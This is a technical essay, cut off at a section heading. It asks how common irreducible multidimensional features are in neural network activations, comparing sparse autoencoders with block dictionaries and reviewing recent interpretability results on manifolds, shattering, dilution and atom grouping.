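# Dictionary learning with multidimensional units as a test of how common irreducible features are

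## Irreducible features and ways to measure how common they are

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that the next layer works on. A language model has one such list at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), and many vision models have one for each image patch. Researchers call the list an activation and treat it as a vector $x$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is often in the thousands. A single entry of the vector seldom has a meaning that a person can recognize, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as that a text is in French or which weekday it has just mentioned. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, depends heavily on finding features.

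Most tools for finding features assume that each feature takes up a single direction in activation space. Some features don't, such as the days of the week, which several language models represent on a circle and therefore in two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched two models for such features and found only a few that a person could interpret. They could not tell why. They may have failed to recognise others, most may lie in more than two dimensions, the search may have been too weak, or there may not be many. Newer dictionaries, which look for subspaces and curved shapes directly, might distinguish between these explanations.

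### The standard sparse autoencoder

In this field, a dictionary is a large learned set of units. Any given activation can be rebuilt by adding up a few of them. In the standard version, each unit is a single direction, called an atom.

The usual way to learn such a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. It has an encoder, which turns the activation into $m$ coefficients, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and a decoder, which uses the coefficients to rebuild the activation:

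$$z = \sigma(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j + b'.$$

Here $d_j$ is the $j$-th atom, a vector of length one, and the coefficient $z_j \ge 0$ is how strongly it fires. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most of the coefficients at zero. This restriction is needed because, with more atoms than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation.

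Several sparsity rules are in use. An older one adds a penalty to the training loss, so the SAE minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, and JumpReLU sets to zero any coefficient below a threshold learned for each atom. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual generation, uses recent TopK and JumpReLU SAEs in which some hundreds of atoms fire on an activation, out of tens or hundreds of thousands.

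All of this rests on a hypothesis about how the network stores its features. Writing $t$ for the input, it is

$$x(t) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(t)\, v_i , \qquad f_i(t) \in \mathbb{R},$$

with few of the $f_i(t)$ different from zero. Each feature has one fixed direction $v_i$ and, on each input, one number for its strength. The number of features $M$ may far exceed $d$, a situation known as superposition, provided that the directions are nearly at right angles and few features are active together.

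In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved that if activations follow the formula exactly and the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity reproduces them, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many atoms on some inputs. They used a companion theorem to predict that SAEs of different sizes should share many of their atoms, and tested this on two text-embedding models with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs of size 4,096 had a close match in every larger SAE. This is good evidence that much of the structure in these models is stable and direction-like, but weaker evidence against multidimensional features, because Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with one another and did not fit a dictionary with multidimensional units.

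### Activations as sums of points from subspaces

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah pointed out that the phrase "linear representation" had covered two different claims. One is that features combine by addition and grow in strength by scaling. The other is that every feature is one-dimensional. Olah considered the first claim much deeper, and it still holds if some features have several dimensions.

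Dropping the restriction to one dimension gives a more general model:

$$x(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} V_i\, f_i(t) + \xi, \qquad f_i(t) \in \mathbb{R}^{d_i}.$$

The matrix $V_i$ has $d_i$ orthogonal columns, which span the subspace of feature $i$. The vector $f_i(t)$ gives a position in that subspace and is zero when the feature is inactive; $\xi$ is noise. If every $d_i$ equals one, each matrix is a single column and the formula reduces to that of the standard SAE. The one-direction hypothesis is therefore a special case, and the dispute is over how many of the $d_i$ are larger than one.

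*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for recovering the decomposition, which requires the subspaces to be nearly orthogonal when many features are active. The condition is $s < \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$, where $s$ is the most features that may be active at once and $\mu$ is the largest inner product between unit vectors from two different subspaces. With $\mu = 0.05$, ten features can be active. A hundred would need $\mu$ below about 0.005, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of around 0.016. Recovery may well work when the condition isn't met, but the condition doesn't guarantee recovery in real models.

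Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write much the same model as a sparse sum of points on manifolds, which are curved, low-dimensional shapes such as circles. In this model, a single direction in a standard SAE is a ray, a half-line extending outwards from the origin. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that decomposing an activation therefore means finding both which features are present and where the activation lies within each of them. Sparsity should limit the number of features present but not constrain the position within each feature. A block dictionary does this by using units called blocks, each made of several directions that switch on and off together. It measures sparsity by counting active blocks and leaves the coordinates inside them free.

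Engels and colleagues proved that the number of nearly orthogonal subspaces that fit into $d$ dimensions grows exponentially with $d$, but in their lower bound the exponent falls with the square of the largest feature dimension. The gap between their lower and upper bounds is wide. If the true number is near the lower bound, a network that stores features in more dimensions than they need can fit far fewer of them, and we would expect multidimensional features mainly where the data require them.

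### Which multidimensional features are irreducible

The sum of subspaces is too permissive for counting multidimensional features, because it lets us combine the directions of two unrelated one-dimensional features into a plane and call the result a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues gave a definition that rules this out.

They define a $d_f$-dimensional feature as a function $f$ from a subset of the inputs into $\mathbb{R}^{d_f}$, and call the feature active on that subset. Over the active inputs, $f$ has some probability distribution. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift the coordinates,

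$$R f + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R \text{ orthonormal},$$

so that the distribution $p(a,b)$ of the two parts takes at least one of these forms:

$$\text{separable:}\quad p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

$$\text{mixture:}\quad p(a,b) = w\, p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\, p_2(a,b), \quad 0<w<1 .$$

In the separable case, the two parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are the suggested example: place names have both, but if knowing one tells you nothing about the other, they are two features that happen to occur together. In the mixture case, a share $w$ of the active inputs follows $p_1(a)\,\delta(b)$, where $\delta(b)$ is a spike at $b=0$, so these inputs have no $b$ part. The rest follow $p_2$, which does not overlap with $p_1(a)\,\delta(b)$. Dog breeds would be a mixture if a model gave each breed its own axis, because the poodle coordinate would be zero for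 every other breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift brings it into either form.

A circular feature with value $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where the angle $\theta$ is uniformly distributed, is irreducible. Its coordinates $a$ and $b$ are dependent under any rotation of the axes, because $a^2 + b^2 = 1$ and so knowing $a$ leaves at most two possible values for $b$. The feature is also not a mixture, because that would require some straight line to have positive probability. A line meets the circle in at most two points, which have probability zero because $\theta$ is continuous.

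Weekdays are hard to classify because there are only seven of them. Engels and colleagues found that the activations for weekday tokens clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with none between neighbouring days. If each cluster were a single point, a line through two corners would contain two of the seven values, and the strict definition would class the feature as a mixture. There is still evidence for an irreducible circle, because the clusters have some width and the positions between them have meaning. When the prompt was "very early on Monday" or "very late on Monday", Mistral 7B's activation moved along the circle towards Sunday or Tuesday. Olah had proposed such continuity as a reason to prefer one multidimensional feature to a set of one-dimensional features that fire together. For real activations, Engels and colleagues replaced the strict conditions with two numerical indices,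 which measure how far a feature is from being separable or a mixture. Irreducibility is therefore a matter of degree, and any estimate of how common it is depends on the chosen threshold.

Peng and colleagues object to taking curved shapes as evidence at all. They fed one of their embedding models the 366 dates of a leap year, took the coefficients of twelve month-related atoms from their largest SAE, and discarded the atoms' directions. The coefficients alone, projected onto their main axes of variation, already showed manifold structure. So did the coefficients of eight colour-related atoms for 374 colours. They chose the atoms by exploratory inspection, so the results show that this can happen but not how often. The definition only partly resolves the objection. If each month's atom is zero on most dates, the twelve-dimensional bundle is a mixture and hence reducible, but someone looking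 only at its leading plane will see a closed curve and may well count it as irreducible.

The definition is also purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on how a feature's values are distributed over a body of text, so whether the feature counts as irreducible can change with the text. A feature whose values follow a Gaussian distribution always counts as separable, because a rotation makes its coordinates independent, even if the network's later layers use those coordinates only together.

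### The dimension of a manifold and the dimension of its subspace

A circle is one-dimensional as a manifold, because a single angle fixes a position on it, but the smallest linear subspace that contains it has two dimensions. The $d_f$ in the definition of a feature is the dimension of the linear space the values occupy, so $d_f = 2$ for the circle. Sorting features by manifold dimension would class the weekday circle as one-dimensional and leave the best-known irreducible feature out of the count.

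The subspace can have many more dimensions than the manifold. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has well-studied neurons that respond to curves of particular orientations. Fel and colleagues found that one block with room for 16 dimensions held the whole family. Orientation is a single angle, but the block's contribution combined three loops, which go round once, twice and three times as the angle completes a turn and account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each loop needs its own plane, so 89% of the variance of this one-dimensional manifold takes up six dimensions. Olah's remarks suggest that this may be because neighbouring points on a smooth manifold are nearly parallel, and bending the manifold through further dimensions makes them easier to tell apart.

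Language models have shapes of this kind too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track a character count, a single number, and represents it on a low-dimensional curved manifold.

A feature's dimension depends on whether its intensity is counted. If a feature can be more or less strongly present, every point of its manifold extends into a ray, and a circle becomes a disc or a cone. The weekday feature in GPT-2 was closer to a cone, since the largest axis of variation in its cluster was overall strength and the circle appeared on the second and third axes. This feature can be described as a one-dimensional manifold in two dimensions or, with intensity, as a two-dimensional surface in three. Either description works, but a comparison between dictionaries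 must use the same one throughout, because a block must be wide enough for the span it is meant to hold.

### Three measures of prevalence

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) examines a layer of the language model Qwen 3.5 and describes multidimensional geometry as prevalent there. It also reports that, with sparsity applied, most dictionary units have very low rank, with a tail of higher-dimensional ones. Both statements can be true, because how common multidimensional geometry is depends on what is counted and what total it is divided by.

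Prevalence here means the share of a model's features, at a given layer and on a given body of data, that are irreducible. There are at least three ways to take that share. Let $I$ be the set of irreducible features, $M$ the number of all features, $q_i$ the fraction of tokens on which feature $i$ fires, and $m_i = V_i f_i$ its contribution to the activation. Then

$$P_{\text{count}} = \frac{|I|}{M}, \qquad P_{\text{firings}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} q_i}{\sum_{i} q_i}, \qquad P_{\text{variance}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} \mathrm{Var}(m_i)}{\sum_{i} \mathrm{Var}(m_i)} .$$

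Suppose a layer has 900 one-dimensional features, each firing on 0.1% of tokens, and 100 irreducible ones, each firing on 2%. The prevalence of irreducible features is 10% by count but about 69% by firings. The one-dimensional features together fire $900 \times 0.001 = 0.9$ times per token on average and the irreducible ones $100 \times 0.02 = 2$ times, so the irreducible share is $2/2.9$. Two people could agree on these numbers and still describe the layer differently, one calling irreducible features a small minority and the other saying they make up most of its activity.

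The share by variance also depends on the size of the contributions. If every active feature adds a vector of the same length, the share stays close to 69%. If the one-dimensional features add vectors twice as long, each of their firings counts four times as much, and the share drops to about 36%. The variances of individual features add up to the variance of the whole activation only when contributions from different features are uncorrelated or at right angles, which is at best approximately true in superposition.

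Prevalence by count is the most natural reading of the question and the hardest to estimate. Olah noted that an SAE with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model it was trained on, a version of Claude, had information about individual coffee shops. This suggests that there are at least a hundred times more features than the SAE had found, nearly all of them very rare. If we added 9,000 one-dimensional features to the example, each firing on one token in a million, prevalence by count would fall from 10% to 1%, but prevalence by firings would still be 69%.

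Dictionaries are likely to miss these rare features. In the theory of Peng and colleagues, an SAE of limited size recovers the most frequent features first. (They use "prevalence" in a different sense, to mean how often a feature fires.) Their theorem covers only one-dimensional features, but it would be surprising if blocks behaved very differently. The count also depends on what one treats as a single feature. A standard SAE tends to spread a multidimensional feature over several atoms. If it used seven atoms for each of the 100 irreducible features in the example, it would appear to contain 1,600 one-dimensional features and no others. The shares by firings and by variance are better targets for a first estimate because they give little weight to the rare features.

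### The proposed test

Nobody has a list of a real model's features from which to compute any of these shares. The proposal is instead to train a standard SAE and a block dictionary on the same activations and compare how well they describe them, as measured by accuracy at a given sparsity, the number of bits needed, or how well people can interpret the units. If nearly all features are one-dimensional, the additional coordinates inside a block should be mostly wasted. If many are irreducible, the SAE must use several atoms where the block dictionary uses one block, so it should describe the activations less well.

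A block dictionary may, however, fit better only because its units have more free coordinates, or because one-dimensional features that often fire together can be encoded more compactly as a group. Even a comparison that controls for both effects gives a single result for the activations as a whole, and a few frequent irreducible features could produce a better fit as easily as many rare ones.

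## What a standard sparse autoencoder does with a multidimensional feature

A standard SAE can reconstruct activations well even if irreducible features are common, although each of its atoms is a single direction. For example, a feature might be a circle in a plane of activation space. Two perpendicular atoms could reproduce every point on the circle exactly if their coefficients could be negative. SAE coefficients cannot be negative, but three atoms spaced 120° apart can also reproduce every point exactly, with at most two firing at once. A ring of a hundred atoms, each firing on its own short arc, would come very close. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) notes that reconstruction can succeed under all such arrangements, although they differ in how the atoms are organised across examples.

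Good reconstruction by an SAE is therefore not evidence that a model's features are one-dimensional. Any evidence about their dimensionality has to come from how many atoms the SAE uses for one feature and which atoms activate together.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. An SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if one fixed set $S$ of atoms, no larger than the dimension $k$ of the subspace that contains the manifold, satisfies

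$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j(x)\, d_j \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}.$$

The SAE itself assigns the coefficients $z_j(x)$, so the atoms must span the right subspace and the encoder must use them at every point.

In shattering, each atom fires on one patch of the manifold, and a different atom fires on the next. A shattered weekday circle would have one atom for Monday, another for Tuesday, and so on. In dilution, several atoms fire at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold, so no small fixed set accounts for all of it. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's own plain-language account of this work, gives an example from a real SAE. On a manifold for temperature, an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and an atom for extreme heat at the other. Someone reading the labels one at a time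 would count two ordinary one-dimensional features.

### The number of atoms a feature needs

How far an SAE has to split a feature depends on how many atoms it can afford to fire for it. Dalili and Mahdavi proved a lower bound. Suppose that a feature's values lie at distance $t$ from the origin in a $d$-dimensional subspace and fill at least a patch of the sphere of that radius. If at most $k$ atoms may fire for the feature, with $k < d$, then keeping every error below $\varepsilon$ takes at least

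$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

atoms, where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the size of the patch. The proof compares areas. Any $k$ atoms span a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the points within $\varepsilon$ of that subspace form a thin band on the sphere, with an area that shrinks like $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. There are at most about $N^k$ ways to choose the atoms, so $N^k(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$ cannot fall below some constant if the bands are to cover the patch. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a basis of $d$ atoms reconstructs the feature exactly and the problem disappears.

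For example, on a circle of radius 1, with one active atom per point and a maximum error of 0.1, an atom can reconstruct the points within $\arcsin(0.1) \approx 5.7°$ of its direction, an arc of about 11.5°. If its coefficient may be negative, it also covers the opposite arc, for a total of about 23°. Covering the full circle takes 16 atoms with signed coefficients or 32 with non-negative ones.

| Atoms active at once | Coefficients | Atoms needed for the circle | Largest error |
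|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | signed | 16 | 10% |
| 1 | non-negative | 32 | 10% |
| 2 | signed | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | non-negative | 3 | 0 |

With one active atom, halving the error on a circle doubles the number of atoms needed. This number grows much faster in higher dimensions. For a six-dimensional feature, it scales as the inverse of the error to the fifth power, so an error of 10% takes $10^5$ atoms, up to a constant factor. If three atoms can be active at once, the exponent drops from 5 to 1.

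The bound concerns the budget for a single feature, but a TopK SAE shares one budget among all the features active on an input. Dalili and Mahdavi tested such an SAE, with 4,096 atoms, on synthetic activations with 768 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of four features from a set of 256, each of which had between 1 and 16 dimensions. With 64 atoms active, the SAE used about two atoms for each dimension of a feature: 2.0 for one-dimensional features, 8.1 for four-dimensional ones and 31.8 for sixteen-dimensional ones. Since the coefficients are non-negative, we would expect two atoms per dimension if the SAE gives each axis one atom in each direction.

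With 32 atoms active, results for features of up to twelve dimensions hardly changed, but the count for sixteen-dimensional features rose to 647. The SAE also explained only 47% of the variance within their subspaces, down from 93%. Splitting on this scale therefore shows up as poor reconstruction, at least if one measures reconstruction feature by feature. In a language model, nobody can do that for unknown features, and a few badly reconstructed ones may barely change the overall figure.

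### When an SAE has reason to use more atoms than it needs

A large enough budget makes capture possible, but training may not achieve it. Bhalla and colleagues proved a recovery theorem that gives three conditions under which capture should occur. First, some set of $k$ atoms must span exactly the manifold's subspace. Second, the inner product of any two distinct atoms in the dictionary must be smaller in absolute value than $1/(2k-1)$, which is $1/3$ for a circle and $1/11$ for a manifold that needs six dimensions. Third, the SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold must be low. Under these conditions, an idealised encoder that uses orthogonal matching pursuit captures the manifold with an error of the same order as the reconstruction error. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks atoms one at a time to fit the part of the input that is still unexplained, and refits the coefficients after each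 pick.

These conditions are hard to meet. The theorem assumes that training has found the right atoms, and its encoder may use negative coefficients. An SAE with non-negative coefficients needs at least three atoms to cover a circle centred on the origin. Among any three lines in a plane, two lie within 60° of each other, so at least two of these atoms have an inner product of 0.5 or more in absolute value, which is above the limit of $1/3$. Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters of atoms joined by inner products of 0.5 or more in a published SAE for Mistral 7B, so it exceeds the limit too. The theorem shows that directions can in principle represent a manifold compactly, but it gives little reason to expect this of the SAEs in use.

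Training an SAE with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients, gives a reason to expect extra atoms. If a point lies at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular atoms, its coefficients are both $1/\sqrt{2}$, which add up to $\sqrt{2}$. A third atom pointing straight at it would need a single coefficient of 1. The extra atom reduces the penalty, even though it doesn't enlarge the subspace that the dictionary can reach.

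Dalili and Mahdavi show that the argument holds for every direction in the subspace except those of the basis atoms. With penalty weight $\lambda$, the best code in the basis shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of size $\lambda$ along each axis. On some region of inputs, a new unit-length atom with coordinates $c$ in the basis has inner product $\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$ with this error. Activating the atom lowers the loss whenever that product exceeds $\lambda$, which it does on this region because $\lVert c\rVert_1 > 1$ for any unit vector that doesn't lie along an axis. For the diagonal atom, $\lVert c\rVert_1 = \sqrt{2}$.

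On a circle, the incentive to add atoms is limited. The penalty for a point, averaged over all angles, is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ with the two-atom basis and 1 with an infinitely fine ring of atoms, about a fifth less. On a sphere in six dimensions, the average penalty with the basis is about 2.04, and an enormous number of atoms could reduce it by more than half.

An $\ell_1$ penalty can also have the opposite effect and make the SAE drop a feature's variation altogether. In Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, the setting is an activation with one stable component plus variation of typical size $b$ spread evenly over $n$ further dimensions. Even when the dictionary contains a perfect basis, the share of this variation that survives is at most

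$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

The more dimensions share the variation, the smaller each coordinate becomes, until most are too small for a nonzero coefficient to reduce the reconstruction error by more than the penalty it adds. For $\lambda/b = 0.5$, at most about 5% survives when $n = 64$ and 0.3% when $n = 144$. For $n = 4$ the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. Circles and other low-dimensional features therefore avoid this effect, but for a feature with many dimensions, the autoencoder could learn only a single ordinary-looking atom that represents whatever stable cue accompanies the feature. Ma and colleagues prove a similar theorem for TopK.

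### TopK and the effect of intensity

Dalili and Mahdavi point out that their $\ell_1$ result does not extend to TopK training. TopK limits the number of active atoms but does not penalize the size of their coefficients, so the diagonal point takes up two places instead of one. Replacing the two atoms with one helps only if another feature needs the freed place.

Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data built from known manifolds. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, tori, helices and line segments, made six variants of each, and placed the resulting 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training examples was the sum of points from four manifolds plus a little noise. The SAEs had 512 atoms, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time. To measure how well an SAE captured the manifolds, they selected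 a few atoms for each manifold, set all other coefficients to zero, and calculated how much of the manifold's true contribution the selected atoms explained (a restricted $R^2$).

The SAEs captured manifolds best with about four active atoms. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds had to share atoms, and each manifold was shattered. When many more were active, redundant atoms fired at every point and the manifolds were diluted. No setting in the sweep gave both enough coefficients and a compact set of atoms. The shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average, so representing four of them exactly would take about ten signed coefficients, more than four active atoms can supply. Allowing more active atoms would have made room for a basis, but the extra atoms that fired were redundant.

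The number of atoms an SAE uses for a feature also depends on whether the feature varies in intensity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on one synthetic manifold at a time. With an $\ell_1$ penalty and points on a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling slightly as the SAE tiled the circle with dozens of atoms. For hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss levelled off only after at least 10,000 atoms. When the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, again one for each direction of each axis.

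This seems to contradict the $\ell_1$ argument that extra directions lower the loss at any radius. The encoder is the likely explanation. A ReLU atom fires when the activation's component along the atom's direction exceeds a threshold. At a fixed radius, a high threshold limits firing to a short arc. When the radius varies, the same atom fires on strong activations from a wide range of angles and misses weak ones that point in its own direction. Dalili and Mahdavi assume that every input gets its optimal coefficients, which such an encoder can't produce.

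The protection may not carry over to TopK SAEs. A TopK encoder compares atoms, and (leaving biases aside) scaling the activation doesn't change their order, so the encoder can divide a plane by angle at any radius. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues mapped where each atom dominates in the subspace of the weekday manifold and found that TopK SAEs divide that subspace by angle.

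### What SAEs trained on language models do

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. Most had 64 to 256 active atoms, and they analysed only SAEs that explained at least 85% of the variance. They chose continuous concepts such as temperature, age, colour, year and weekday, and obtained activations by varying the value in a fixed sentence, such as "They are {age} years old." They then added atoms one at a time and tracked how much of each manifold's variation the chosen atoms explained.

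The explained variance kept rising well past the number of dimensions that each manifold occupies, which is dilution by the definitions above. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some atoms that fired for years with a particular final digit and others that represented the decade. The atoms pointed in rather different directions from one SAE to another, but the SAEs agreed closely on how they arranged the points of a given manifold. This is what one would expect if the manifold were the real unit and each SAE divided it up in its own way.

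Bhalla and colleagues chose these concepts because they expected them to have a continuous structure, so the result shows how SAEs treat such features but doesn't measure how common they are. TopK SAEs diluted two- and three-dimensional manifolds even with up to 256 active atoms. Neither the $\ell_1$ argument nor the covering bound predicts this, unless hundreds of features had to share the active atoms.

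Dalili and Mahdavi counted atoms in published SAEs. In the one for Mistral 7B, 77 atoms responded selectively to the names of months, but the twelve that contributed most to the circular arrangement accounted for only 28% of the activity. Some of the 77 may well represent something other than position in the year, such as the kind of sentence a month appears in. Dalili and Mahdavi also clustered atoms by direction and divided the size of each cluster by the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 in the Mistral SAE and 2.18 in one for GPT-2, so the redundancy was fairly modest.

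### Whether a few manifolds could fill a dictionary

If splitting a common manifold ever more finely keeps reducing the loss, a larger SAE may do that instead of finding rarer features. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of allocation. Feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$ and contributes a loss $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ atoms, and the SAE has $N$ atoms to distribute:

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \dots} \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

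They assume that features become rarer according to $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so a shrinking share of the atoms goes to new features. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most frequent feature was a manifold with a slowly falling loss and every other feature needed just one atom, an SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million features.

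Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real SAEs. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions they measured $\beta \approx 0.05$, low enough to be a problem under nearly any plausible $\alpha$. When intensity varies, the loss levels off early, which amounts to a very large $\beta$ and removes the problem. The weekday feature in GPT-2 suggests that intensity varies in practice, since its largest axis of variation is its overall strength.

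The other exponent, $\alpha$, is even harder to estimate. They infer a value of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from the firing rates of atoms in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. But the slopes they measured were between −0.57 and −0.74, and since their formula sets the slope to $-(1+\alpha)$, these would make $\alpha$ negative, outside the range the model covers. Splitting also distorts the firing rates, so they would be a poor guide to the frequencies of the underlying features in any case.

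A more direct check is to look for atoms that point in nearly the same direction, because atoms must do so when very many of them tile a small manifold. Michaud and colleagues found no large share of such atoms in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined, the neighbour never fired. An SAE for the image classifier InceptionV1 had a larger share of near-parallel atoms, but these could be duplicates.

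The evidence so far is against the extreme case, in which a handful of manifolds take up most of a dictionary. Moderate splitting across many features would be much harder to see, because the atoms for one feature need not be very similar. Twelve atoms evenly spaced round a circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.87 to their neighbours, and atoms spread over a manifold with more dimensions can lie further apart. The Mistral SAE has 65,536 atoms. If every irreducible feature took 77 of them, as the months appear to, about 850 such features would fill the dictionary, and 85 would fill a tenth of it.

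### Grouping atoms after training

An SAE may represent a feature well but spread it across several atoms, so comparing single atoms with whole blocks would be unfair to the SAE. A fairer baseline first tries to group those atoms.

Engels and colleagues clustered atoms by the cosine similarity of their directions. This can fail when atoms capture a circle compactly, because they may be perpendicular, and when atoms tile it, because those on opposite sides point away from each other. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look at when atoms fire. Plain correlations are a poor measure, since two atoms may fire together only because both respond to legal documents, for example. Partial correlations, computed from the inverse of the covariance matrix, measure the correlation that remains between two atoms after accounting for all the others. For Gaussian data, a partial correlation of zero means that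 the two are independent given the rest. This isn't guaranteed for SAE coefficients, which are far from Gaussian because they are mostly zero and never negative.

The alternative that Bhalla and colleagues propose comes from the physics of magnets. The Ising model keeps only whether each atom is on ($s_j = 1$) or off ($s_j = -1$) and fits a distribution of the form

$$\log p(s) = h^\top s + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^\top J s + \text{constant},$$

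where $h$ has one entry for each atom and $J$ is a symmetric matrix with zeros on its diagonal. The entry $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ fires on its own. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is zero exactly when atoms $i$ and $j$ are independent given all the others. Atoms that capture a manifold fire together and have positive couplings, while those that shatter it exclude one another and have negative ones. The method therefore ignores the sign and uses the Louvain algorithm, which finds densely connected communities in a network, to divide the atoms into groups. As a final check, the coefficients within a group should vary mainly along a few axes.

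Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings and no clear communities. The Llama SAEs represented the manifolds this way, so grouping is least reliable where it is most needed. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping a workaround. They compared five similarity measures on the three strongest atoms for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature). Ising couplings separated the manifolds well, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one atom fires given that another does, and nine atoms are too few to rank the two. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. It isn't known how many manifolds it missed.

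Other results are mixed. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report little success with correlations and Ising couplings on SAEs they trained on vision models. On synthetic data, grouping by partial correlations closed more than half of the gap between single atoms and blocks, but it did worse when separate features tended to fire together.

Grouping an SAE's atoms doesn't change its reconstructions or the number of active atoms. It affects how well the dictionary isolates individual features, how many units it needs for them, and how many bits it takes to specify which units are active. Grouping can also make separate one-dimensional features look like one multidimensional feature, because features that depend on each other will end up in the same group. A group of atoms should therefore pass the same irreducibility test as a block before it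 counts as an irreducible feature.

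## Dictionaries built from sums of subspaces

To compare a standard SAE with a block dictionary is to compare two hypotheses about how a network composes its activations. Even the familiar kinds of SAE differ in this respect, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed by writing the last step of an SAE's encoder as a projection. The encoder computes a vector $v$ of raw coefficients and then moves to the nearest point of a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$:

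$$z = \arg\min_{u \in \mathcal{S}} \lVert u - v \rVert^2 .$$

For a ReLU encoder, $\mathcal{S}$ contains all non-negative vectors. For TopK, it contains only those with at most $k$ nonzero entries. The permitted set determines the shape of the region in which each atom fires, and a feature can have its own atom only if its activations fit a region of that shape. A ReLU or JumpReLU atom fires on one side of a flat boundary, so such a boundary must separate the feature from all others. A TopK atom fires over a range of angles, but TopK uses the same number of atoms for every activation, however many dimensions the activation's features have.

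Hindupur and colleagues tested this on five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more atoms for the larger clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them. A second test, in two dimensions, measured how well single atoms picked out a cluster, using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on one that no line could separate. SpaDE, an SAE that Hindupur and colleagues designed for such cases, scored 1 on both. Each of its units is a point in activation space and fires when the activation is close to it. In all these tests only one concept was present at a time, so the results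 don't show how well the dictionaries work on sums of features.

In the test of prevalence, the SAE and the block dictionary should use the same selection rule, because a difference between TopK and JumpReLU could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between atoms and blocks. A block dictionary with a fixed block size and a fixed number of active blocks still treats all features as having the same dimension and all activations as equally complex, so it applies TopK's restriction to blocks instead of atoms.

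### Older work on groups of variables

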